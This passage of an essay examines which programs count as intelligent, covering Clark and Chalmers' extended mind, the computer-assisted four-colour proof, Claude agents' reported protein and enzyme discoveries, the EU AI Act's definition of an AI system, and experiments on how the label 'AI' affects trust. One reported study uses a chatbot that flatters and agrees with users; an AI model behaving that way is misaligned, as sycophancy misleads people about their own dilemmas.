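The third premise is the most contentious. Clark and Chalmers support it with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together. Players need about a second to turn a block in their heads, but only about a third of a second to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen. They therefore often use the button to find out whether a block fits. If a chip in the player's brain did the turning, we would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to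 treat the screen differently only because it is outside the player's head.

The second premise keeps the conclusion from covering every reference book. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) list three conditions that Clark later set for an outside resource to count. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must accept its information more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to access when needed.

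The main objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a close connection to a mind doesn't make a thing part of that mind. They compare this to the metal strip in a thermostat, which expands and contracts with the temperature of the room. The strip and the room affect each other constantly, but nobody concludes that the expansion takes place in the room as well as in the strip.

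Clark replied that the connection was never supposed to turn the notebook into a thinker. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it belongs to a mind because of its role in a larger system. This is a fair reply, since the third premise is about roles. Adams and Aizawa also deny that the roles are the same. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and a notebook has no such pattern. A defender can say that having a belief doesn't require these quirks. Whether that answer works depends on how closely the two roles must match, and philosophers still disagree about that.

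On the ordinary view, as Erler and Müller put it, a calculator spares us the mathematical reasoning and doesn't improve our ability to do it. If the calculator is instead part of its owner's mind, as the argument claims, then the owner has become better at multiplication, but the calculator itself is still no more intelligent than a neuron.

Under Clark's conditions, AlphaFold isn't part of the mind of the biologist who orders a laboratory test, because she doesn't accept its predictions automatically. Oddly, it could be part of the mind of a careless colleague who believes whatever it predicts. A chess cheat who plays every move given by an engine hidden in his shoe meets the conditions even better. Tournament officials still disqualify him, because the tournament is meant to compare people without engines. Whether to judge the person alone or the person with the tool depends partly on why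 we are judging.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. It was the first famous theorem whose proof needed a computer.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest. It can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, put the region back, and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions "reducible" if they can rule it out of the smallest five-colour map in a similar way.

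Every map has a region with five or fewer neighbours, but nobody could show that a single region with five neighbours is reducible. Appel and Haken therefore looked for a list of larger reducible clusters of regions such that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. Since that map can't contain a reducible cluster, such a list would prove that no such map exists.

Their list had about 1,800 clusters, and later versions needed fewer. They showed by hand that every candidate map must contain at least one of them. The computer checked that each cluster was reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 essentially different colourings. For each one, the program tested whether the colouring could be extended into the cluster, directly or after swapping two colours along a chain of regions outside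 it. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

In *Scientific American* in 1977, Appel and Haken described a larger role for the computer than this account does, in which the people had the ideas and the computer did the drudgery. While they were developing the list, they used another program to try out arguments, and they kept improving it for two years. They wrote that it then began to behave like a chess-playing machine, combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own.

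People received the credit for the proof. Appel and Haken wrote the first part of the published version, and John Koch, a graduate student who worked on the checking programs, was a coauthor of the second. Appel and Haken shared the Fulkerson Prize in 1979. The later debate was about whether they had a proof at all. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey all of it, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner answered much of this objection by using Coq, a general proof-checking program, to verify the entire argument.

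Credit is a poor guide to where the intelligence was, because people also get credit for choosing the problem and taking responsibility for the answer. A more informative test is to ask what would have been lost if something else had done each part of the work. Other programs on other machines repeated the reducibility checks, and nothing was lost. Replacing Appel and Haken would have required other people who could construct the list. The program that surprised them is harder to classify, because it combined only their own tricks but produced strategies they hadn't thought of.

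### AI agents that run narrow tools

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and runs other software to carry it out, so it can do some of the biologist's work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design and folding models, and screened the candidates. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Anthropic's staff had given Claude a prompt of roughly 16,000 words. The company Adaptyv Bio judged Claude at least expert-level at running protein design tools, which the company says can take people hours just to set up.

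Agents can also need narrow tools for work that looks much simpler. In a case study published by Anthropic, researchers asked several agents to fetch sequence data from a virus database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers gave the agents gget virus, a retrieval program that follows fixed rules.

#### The search for new enzymes

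A more disputed case followed in September. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system autonomously, with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, built around repeated stretches of DNA, that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme lies beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named such systems array-associated reverse transcriptases (ARTs).

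About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how they went from more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidates, and from those to the 20 most promising. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article first published by The New York Times, adds that people supplied five example enzymes and that the agents wrote their own search software. The work divided roughly as follows:

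| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of enzyme and supplying five examples | Anthropic's scientists |
| Writing the search software | Claude agents |
| Finding similar genes in the databases | the search software |
| Narrowing about 3,500 candidates to 20 | Claude agents |
| Noticing the repeats, counting them and checking the literature | one Claude agent |
| Testing the find in the laboratory | Anthropic's scientists |

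The search software must have done nearly all the sifting, because the agents can have read only a tiny part of the data themselves. The agents processed about 210 million tokens (words or parts of words), while the databases held 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, or about nine clusters for every token.

But the records of the agents' work show that an agent, rather than the search software, noticed the repeats while reading the DNA directly. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts its results by features chosen in advance, so it misses any other kind of oddity. Human experts usually look through the results for this reason, but they can't keep up with the amount of data. An equivalent search program would have worked just as well, but a fixed set of rules in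 place of the agent would probably have missed the repeats.

The discovery was also smaller than some headlines implied. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 study had already described such an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats in that stretch and connect them with the partner gene. People then showed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, and Anthropic still described its function as unknown when it updated its announcement in late October.

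#### The Copenhagen objection

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, partly from the same infection experiment that Claude's agents later used. They had not published any of this, but they had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for their own work.

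Mestre told CNN, in an article Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he saw two explanations. Either Anthropic had trained the model on information from his group, or people had guided the search with more prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thought the second more plausible and said he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished research.

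The two explanations have different consequences for whether Claude's work was intelligent. If the model had absorbed Mestre's drafts, noticing the repeats could have been a kind of recall, like Block's machine producing a stored pun. If scientists steered the search, some of the judgement was theirs. If neither happened, the fact that Mestre's group found the repeats first wouldn't make Claude's work any less intelligent. A student who proves an old theorem without having seen the proof has done much the same thinking as the first person to prove it.

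Outsiders can't easily tell how much people steered Claude, because Anthropic's report didn't give the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI agents are very good at grunt work when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave Claude more credit, because it had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data. Both can be right, since experts chose a promising place to look and Claude recognised something odd there.

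The same question came up in November, when Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of vaults, barrel-shaped particles found in animal cells. They found candidates in bacteria and viruses, and seven of the proteins they produced assembled into vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, called the result exciting but found it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought the laboratory confirmation was a bigger advance than the search, because earlier research had pointed to such proteins in bacteria.

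### Tools and the human standard

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that intelligence belongs to the individual and its tools together, and should not be divided between them. Most of the mental abilities that set people apart, such as writing, mathematics and science, appeared after the human brain had largely stopped evolving. He therefore compares testing a language model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down.

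Krakauer also compared language models on five tests. A single common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among those from the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialisation, including the use of tools. This is weak evidence about tools, because each figure comes from only seven models and the tests were designed for models working without them. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit his claim better, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher with a better memory system around it.

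His claim makes it harder to compare machines with people. A person who copies Stockfish's moves plays exactly as well as Stockfish. If the person and the engine count as one individual, no engine that people can use is superhuman. But if only the machine may use tools, the comparison is unfair to people.

Genewein and colleagues face this problem in defining superintelligence, because better technology makes people more capable and so raises the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To prevent this, the definition requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

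They propose this standard for general systems, but when it is applied to narrow tools, the result depends heavily on the date. People in 2010 already had calculators, so a calculator gives no advantage over them. Deep Blue beat a world champion who had no computer, but it would lose to a team with the chess engines of 2010. Today's Stockfish would beat that team. For AlphaFold, the result also depends on the number of proteins. Given ten years, the experts could usually determine one protein's structure in the laboratory more accurately than AlphaFold predicts it, but they couldn't do this for 200 million proteins.

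Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition not tied to a date, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it could be much harder to meet. Applied to a single task, however, it measures how much the user still contributes. In a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat teams that included grandmasters with engines. They were good at deciding which engine to trust in which position. Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one in an ordinary game usually makes its play worse.

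## How law and public language draw the line

A law on AI has to specify which programs it covers, even if philosophers leave open whether AlphaFold is intelligent. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this by defining an "AI system", and most of the Act doesn't apply to programs outside that definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) describes much debate and lobbying over the wording. That is understandable, because a company that breaks the Act's bans faces fines of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

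### The seven elements of the EU definition

The definition doesn't mention intelligence apart from the letters "AI". The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the definition's seven elements in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The last column of the table applies these explanations to the five test programs.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | Which of the five programs have it |
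|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | any hardware and software, even a quantum computer | all |
| Has some autonomy | produces outputs that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly | all |
| May adapt after release | optional | none |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | goals that developers encode, or that one can deduce from its behaviour | arguably all |
| Infers how to generate outputs | indispensable | AlphaFold, and perhaps others |
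| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | four broad categories | all, on a loose reading |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments through its outputs | has an active effect on its surroundings | all, through their users |

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. A program is autonomous enough if it produces its output by itself, as a pocket calculator does, even if someone has to type in the inputs.

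It is also easier for a system to have an objective than to have a goal in Sutton's sense. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. An objective can be a quantity that developers set the system to minimise, so AlphaFold's training objective counts, even though the program pursues no goal when it is used.

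The Act covers systems that do not learn after release, because it states only that a system "may" adapt. If it required adaptation, it would not cover AlphaFold or any other program whose developers fixed its parameters before release, and a company could avoid the law by preventing its product from learning after release.

That leaves inference, which decides most cases. The Act's phrase is "infers how to generate outputs", which the Commission takes to refer to the period when developers build the system. A system meets the condition if they used a technique that lets it work out how to get from inputs to outputs. This differs from the ordinary sense of "infer", to draw a conclusion from premises, which a calculator could be said to do. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names two families of technique, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The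 latter draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. The recital excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

AlphaFold easily qualifies because its parameters came from training. DENDRAL, an expert system that applied knowledge taken from human experts, is harder to classify. It drew conclusions from encoded knowledge, but it did so by following rules that people wrote.

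### What the guidelines exclude

DENDRAL seems to qualify as an AI system under paragraph 39 of the guidelines, where the Commission lists expert systems among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, along with deductive engines and methods of search and optimisation. One of its examples is early medical expert systems, which used doctors' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

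The next twelve paragraphs exclude four groups of programs:

- Programs that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Commission includes physics simulations in which machine learning makes the calculation faster or estimates parameters for the equations. It gives the example of a weather model with learned components for clouds or turbulence.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, running an ordinary spreadsheet or drawing charts of past sales.
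- "Classical heuristics", or rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, the procedure of working backwards through a tree of moves, with a heuristic evaluation of positions.
- Simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

The chess example is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39, because minimax is a search method. The Commission excludes the program because it can assess positions without having learned from data, but the early medical expert systems didn't learn from data either. An expert system chains its rules together in ways that nobody wrote out in advance, but a chess engine does the same with the rules of chess, so this doesn't distinguish the two. Paragraph 55 also includes "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" among the programs that couldn't cope with the complexity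 of driving a car. The guidelines don't explain how to tell those from the medical expert systems that count as AI.

The Commission discusses only one of the test cases, the minimax program, so the other verdicts below are inferred from its reasoning. Deep Blue and Stockfish have separate rows because only Stockfish has a neural network.

| Program | AI system under the guidelines? | Main reason |
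|---|---|---|
| Calculator | no | carries out rules that people wrote |
| Molecular dynamics simulation | no | applies established equations |
| DENDRAL | probably | expert system |
| Deep Blue | no | minimax with a heuristic evaluation |
| Stockfish since 2020 | probably | learned its evaluation from data |
| AlphaFold | yes | machine learning |

The molecular dynamics simulation is still excluded, even though researchers fitted many of its constants to data, because the exclusion covers parameters that someone estimates and then uses in a physics model. The result for Deep Blue is stranger, because people supplied the knowledge in both DENDRAL and Deep Blue, yet only DENDRAL is likely to count as AI. The "Levels of AGI" table puts Deep Blue on its second-highest level of narrow AI.

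The better reading is probably that Stockfish is included, though a lawyer could also argue for excluding it under paragraph 42. That paragraph excludes learned heuristics that speed up an optimisation method without changing its performance, and Stockfish's network is a learned heuristic inside a search. But paragraph 45 limits the exclusion to improvements in computing efficiency, not changes in how a system makes decisions, and Stockfish's network affects which move the engine plays.

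ECMWF's learned ensemble meets the definition of an AI system, but its physics model, which also forecasts the weather, does not. A physics model with a learned component for clouds doesn't meet it either. Developers could keep replacing parts of the physics with neural networks until no equations were left, and the guidelines don't specify when the program would become an AI system.

These verdicts make little practical difference for the five test programs. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That exemption would normally cover a biologist using AlphaFold in basic research, but not a company that built it into a product for choosing patients' treatments. The European Commission says the vast majority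 of AI systems face no obligations under the Act, since its rules target the riskiest uses.

### Age and performance as reasons for exclusion

The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025. The next day the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, criticised them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

One of ICCL's objections is to a sentence in paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines, which suggests that long-established use can indicate that a system does nothing beyond basic data processing. ICCL replies that the length of time should be irrelevant. The sentence comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance, since it implies that a technique can stop counting as AI by becoming familiar. The Commission also applies the idea inconsistently. Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the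 early 1990s, yet the guidelines give fraud detection as an example of an AI system.

ICCL also objects to excluding programs based on their performance. Under paragraph 49, a program falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the program technically relies on machine learning. Taken literally, the paragraph would exempt a lender's neural network for predicting defaults no better than a simple average. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since its examples are all trivial forecasts, but the paragraph isn't limited to such forecasts.

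The most practical dispute is about logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. It estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome from facts x₁, x₂ and so on:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Fitting the method to past cases sets the weights b. A public authority could use it to estimate whether someone qualifies for a benefit from facts such as income and household size. The result is a learned model, like AlphaFold, though it may have only ten parameters.

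Paragraph 42 mentions linear and logistic regression as established methods outside the definition. ICCL argues that this exclusion applies only when the aim is to make optimisation more efficient, and that a regression used to decide who gets public assistance remains an AI system. It also cites recital 12, which says a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". Regression is a kind of modelling. The Commission nevertheless kept the disputed passages when it formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025.

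The guidelines are easier to defend as a decision about whom to regulate than as an account of what AI is. The other six elements exclude hardly any software, so without a firm limit on inference the Act could reach a shopkeeper's spreadsheet. The law firm Linklaters, in *AI know it when AI see it*, sees some value in the assurance that many traditional computing systems are not the Act's target. Even a technique's age can be relevant to deciding whom to regulate. Statisticians have studied the failures of regression for decades, and European data protection and discrimination law can apply to decisions based on it whether or not anyone calls it AI. A legislator could sensibly save new rules for techniques whose failures people understand less well.

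This defence works well for weather models and satellite networks. It works less well for decisions about benefits, because a formula that everyone understands can still wrongly refuse someone money, and the Act is meant to protect people from such harm. The guidelines also give businesses too little legal certainty about what the Act covers, and another law firm, Matheson, complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that companies had hoped for more. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

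### The 2026 amendments and definitions elsewhere

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made large revisions to the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of "AI system" unchanged. It rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions about company size. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control and to August 2028 for safety components in products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists Commission guidance from 2026 on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but no new guidance on the definition.

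The EU took most of its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mainly rich countries that revised its own definition in November 2023. Both definitions require a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, saying that AI systems vary in both. In its 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD describes its definition as deliberately inclusive, covering simple as well as complex systems, and accepts that people who apply it in a particular setting may have to narrow it. The Commission's exclusions narrow it in this way, so a minimax chess program could count as AI for the OECD but as ordinary software for the Commission.

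The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 follows the OECD's 2019 wording. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". These systems must also use their inputs to perceive real or virtual environments, build models from what they perceive through automated analysis, and use those models to formulate options for information or action.

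The American statute's definition is clearer than the European one about whose objectives count, because it requires people to define them, but it is less clear about simulations. A physics-based weather service arguably meets every condition in the statute, because data assimilation automatically turns observations into a model of the atmosphere. The Commission excludes such a system from the European definition. The statute mainly organises federal research and sets no fines for AI products, so an over-broad definition does less harm there than it would in the AI Act.

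### "Superintelligence" in a single field

Lawmakers have tried to keep ordinary software out of the category of AI, but companies often have an incentive to include it. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, cite a finding that companies identified with AI raise 15 to 50 per cent more in a funding round than other technology start-ups. They also note that parts of Salesforce's "Einstein AI" rely on basic regression, a method the Commission places outside its definition.

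Since 2025 some companies have used "superintelligence" for work in one field. The word normally means a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Harmonic, a start-up whose program Aristotle writes proofs that a computer can check step by step, describes its aim as "mathematical superintelligence". Lila Sciences, which combines AI with automated laboratories, launched publicly in March 2025 promising "scientific superintelligence", a broader aim because science covers many fields.

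Microsoft announced a diagnostic system in June 2025 under the title "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". The system starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and names a disease. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its best version was right 85.5 per cent of the time. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they worked without colleagues, reference books or AI, and the journal publishes unusual cases that a general doctor may never meet. The comparison shows that the system did much better than those doctors under those conditions, but not that it was better than every doctor, which "superhuman" would require.

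Aristotle's best-known early result also fell short of that standard. In July 2025 Harmonic reported that Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, a few of whom solved all six. Harmonic was already using the word then, although mathematical programs have improved a great deal since.

The companies can reply that the adjective in "medical superintelligence" makes clear that the claim is only about medicine. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave a reason for this narrower usage in November 2025, when he argued for building very capable systems for particular domains, partly because people could control them more easily than an unlimited general system.

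That is a serious argument about what to build, but it doesn't require the word "superintelligence". If exceeding people in one field is enough, AlphaFold and a pocket calculator both qualify. "Superhuman" already describes both without implying anything about other tasks. The new usage also makes warnings about superintelligence harder to follow, because most of those warnings concern systems with broad abilities. Microsoft's system is harder to classify because it does a narrow job using general-purpose language models.

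### Whether the label changes people's judgement

What a system is called could matter even to people who never read a definition. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, 397 people gave their impressions of a system that was given one of ten names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The system seemed most complex when it was called "artificial intelligence".

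In the second experiment, 622 people judged workplace decisions made by a human manager or by a system given one of six names. When the task was to evaluate employees' performance, average trust was 2.48 out of 7 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.67 for a "statistical model". People seemed less willing to let an AI judge employees, even though the name made no difference to how able they thought the system was.

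Other experiments found smaller effects, or none. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) varied the verbs instead of the name. They invented eight pairs of products and asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust, or which would give better results. One description in each pair used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product described in human terms, but there were exceptions. In the first round, 185 of 323 people (57 per cent) preferred whichever recommendation system was described as a thinker. For self-driving vehicles described as agents, the split was close to even.

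A plain label may have even less effect once people are using a system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Labelling it as AI did not significantly change how they saw it, perhaps because they already knew what it was. Warnings about flattery and its effects lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to change how far people followed its advice.

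Candrian and Scherer found a label effect in the opposite direction from Langer's. They asked 286 people to predict students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a forecasting system, which half the participants believed was "algorithmic" and half believed was "AI". Both groups saw the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the forecast was off by more than 20 per cent. After that error, trust averaged 67 out of 100 among people who believed the system was AI and 57 among those who believed it was algorithmic. When 657 people forecast the prices of shares and cryptocurrencies, the gap was smaller, at 67 to 63.

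These experiments tested more than the effect of a name, because the researchers also told participants that the algorithm followed fixed rules and the AI learned from data. This difference seems to explain much of the result. Participants in the first experiment rated the algorithm as more likely than the AI to repeat its mistake, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and those who expected a repeat were less satisfied.

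That expectation is wrong for many real systems. If AlphaFold mispredicts a protein's structure today and a biologist enters the same protein tomorrow, it will probably make the same error.

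## What narrow tools show about advanced AI

People draw two opposite lessons about advanced AI from narrow tools like chess engines and AlphaFold, but both lessons need premises beyond the facts about those tools. One is that advanced AI is nothing new, because machines have been superhuman for decades. The other is that machines will beat people at everything else, because they have already done so at chess and then at predicting protein structures.

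### Whether advanced AI is nothing new

The first argument has three premises:

1. Calculators and chess engines have been superhuman for decades.
2. People adapted to them without great difficulty.
3. Advanced AI will do the same thing at more tasks.

The argument concludes that people will also adapt to advanced AI without great difficulty. The first premise is true. The second is roughly true, although "computer" was once a job, and machines eliminated it. The third premise is doubtful.

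Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), accepted the first premise and rejected the third. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him observing that bats interpret sonar, calculators do arithmetic, and chess programs play chess better than people do. He expected software to overtake people at more and more specific tasks. But he thought that other profound issues "arise only with the prospect of machine intellects" general enough to replace people at all tasks.

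His book accordingly defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes people in "virtually all domains of interest". An earlier short essay, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), was stricter and required outdoing people in every significant cognitive domain. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher who thought Bostrom's warnings lacked a proper analysis of how AI works, explained that such a definition has to mention many domains because computers had long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

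Breadth matters partly because it affects what work is left for people. Those who lost their jobs as human computers could take up other work that calculators couldn't do. A system that could replace people at every kind of mental work would leave them none to move to. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is also an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still disagree about whether that would happen, but Deep Blue could not have started one, because it couldn't help design the next chess computer. Bostrom's 2009 essay lists spreadsheets and notepads as aids that raise people's effective intelligence, and a calculator seems to belong with them.

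A more serious version of the argument uses markets and bureaucracies as precedents, which are better ones than calculators. Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* points out that they also process information faster, in larger quantities and more accurately than people can. They do it by reducing the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the entries on a form, much as a computer reduces it to bits. On this view, people have lived for centuries with systems that exceed human abilities in many areas, and can learn from how they managed those systems.

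The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is useful, but it doesn't imply that advanced AI is harmless. Both have done a great deal of damage, and societies developed large bodies of law to control them. Both have also always consisted mostly of people, who can refuse an order or go on strike. An office of AI systems would lack that check.

### Whether narrow successes lead to general ones

An old version of the opposite argument is that engineers will gradually widen narrow programs until they are general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would keep becoming less narrow as developers refined and combined their methods. However, decades of work have made chess engines much stronger at chess without enabling them to do anything else.

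A better argument doesn't depend on any particular narrow program becoming general. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. One of the paper's assumptions is that AI has no "human ceiling", meaning that its progress at a task won't stop when it equals the most capable person. Three claims support this:

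- AI systems have already achieved superhuman performance at several tasks.
- AI development shows a trend towards more general and flexible systems.
- The researchers know of no principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best people.

For the first claim, Shah and colleagues cite Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system Watson, the programs that mastered Go and shogi, and AlphaFold. They measure the lead in chess with Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

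1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. The best engine of 2024 had a rating of 3,643, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The difference of 761 points gives the engine an expected score of 98.8 per cent. That figure is only approximate, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but nobody doubts the conclusion.

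Narrow tools show that machines can exceed human capacity at particular tasks, but they give very little evidence that AI is becoming more general. Shah and colleagues note that Go is harder than chess and that AlphaGo used far more computation than Deep Blue. This is a trend towards harder tasks, and a program can handle a very hard task without being able to do a second one. Their evidence of growing breadth comes from language models such as GPT-3 and its successors, which could translate, write code and answer questions without separate training for each.

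Shah and colleagues call their main evidence for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal", because they looked for arguments that progress would stop at human level and didn't find a good one. They add that AlphaFold and the game-playing programs use methods very different from people's, which suggests that the limits of human thinking don't apply to these programs.

One possible reason for a ceiling is that language models learn first from text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would be only as good as the people it imitated. AlphaGo also started with imitation but was not limited by it. As the essayist Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the program first learned to predict the moves in an archive of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

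Narrow tools are strong evidence against a human ceiling on AI ability where something other than human opinion can check the answers, and much weaker evidence elsewhere. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. AlphaFold was trained on structures measured in laboratories, and in mathematics a program can check proofs. No such standard exists for a good peace treaty or wise advice, which can be judged only by human opinion.

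Shah and colleagues also mention that AI could surpass human level without any individual system being better than a person, if developers automated what people already do and ran it faster and on a much larger scale. They also write that AlphaFold has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. That claim is too strong, because models of this kind often predict that a molecule sits in a protein's pocket even after researchers have blocked the pocket. AlphaFold's predictions are still better than any person's, which is enough for their argument.

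They assume, for planning purposes, that there is no ceiling. If AI systems may surpass the people who supervise them, safety methods can't rely on people alone to check the systems' work, and researchers will need AI to help. This is a sensible precaution even for someone who thinks the third claim is only fairly likely.

### Why AlphaFold and AlphaGo are not superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain.

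Genewein and colleagues set AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them already. This seems right, because a general system doesn't have to give up a computer's strengths to acquire a person's. The report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
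- a larger working memory
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- perfect copying
- direct sharing of what one copy has learned

Some of the superhuman qualities of narrow tools come from running on a computer, so a general system would have them too. This is probably the most useful thing narrow tools show about advanced AI. A calculator is fast, a weather simulation keeps track of millions of values at once, and anyone with the right hardware can install an exact copy of AlphaFold. People can't copy an expert chemist, and training a new one takes decades. If a general system equalled that chemist, its owners could run a thousand copies the next day.

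Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. They also stress that a superintelligence would still face the limits of physics and computation, and might never be able to do some of the things enthusiasts expect of it.

### General models at expert level

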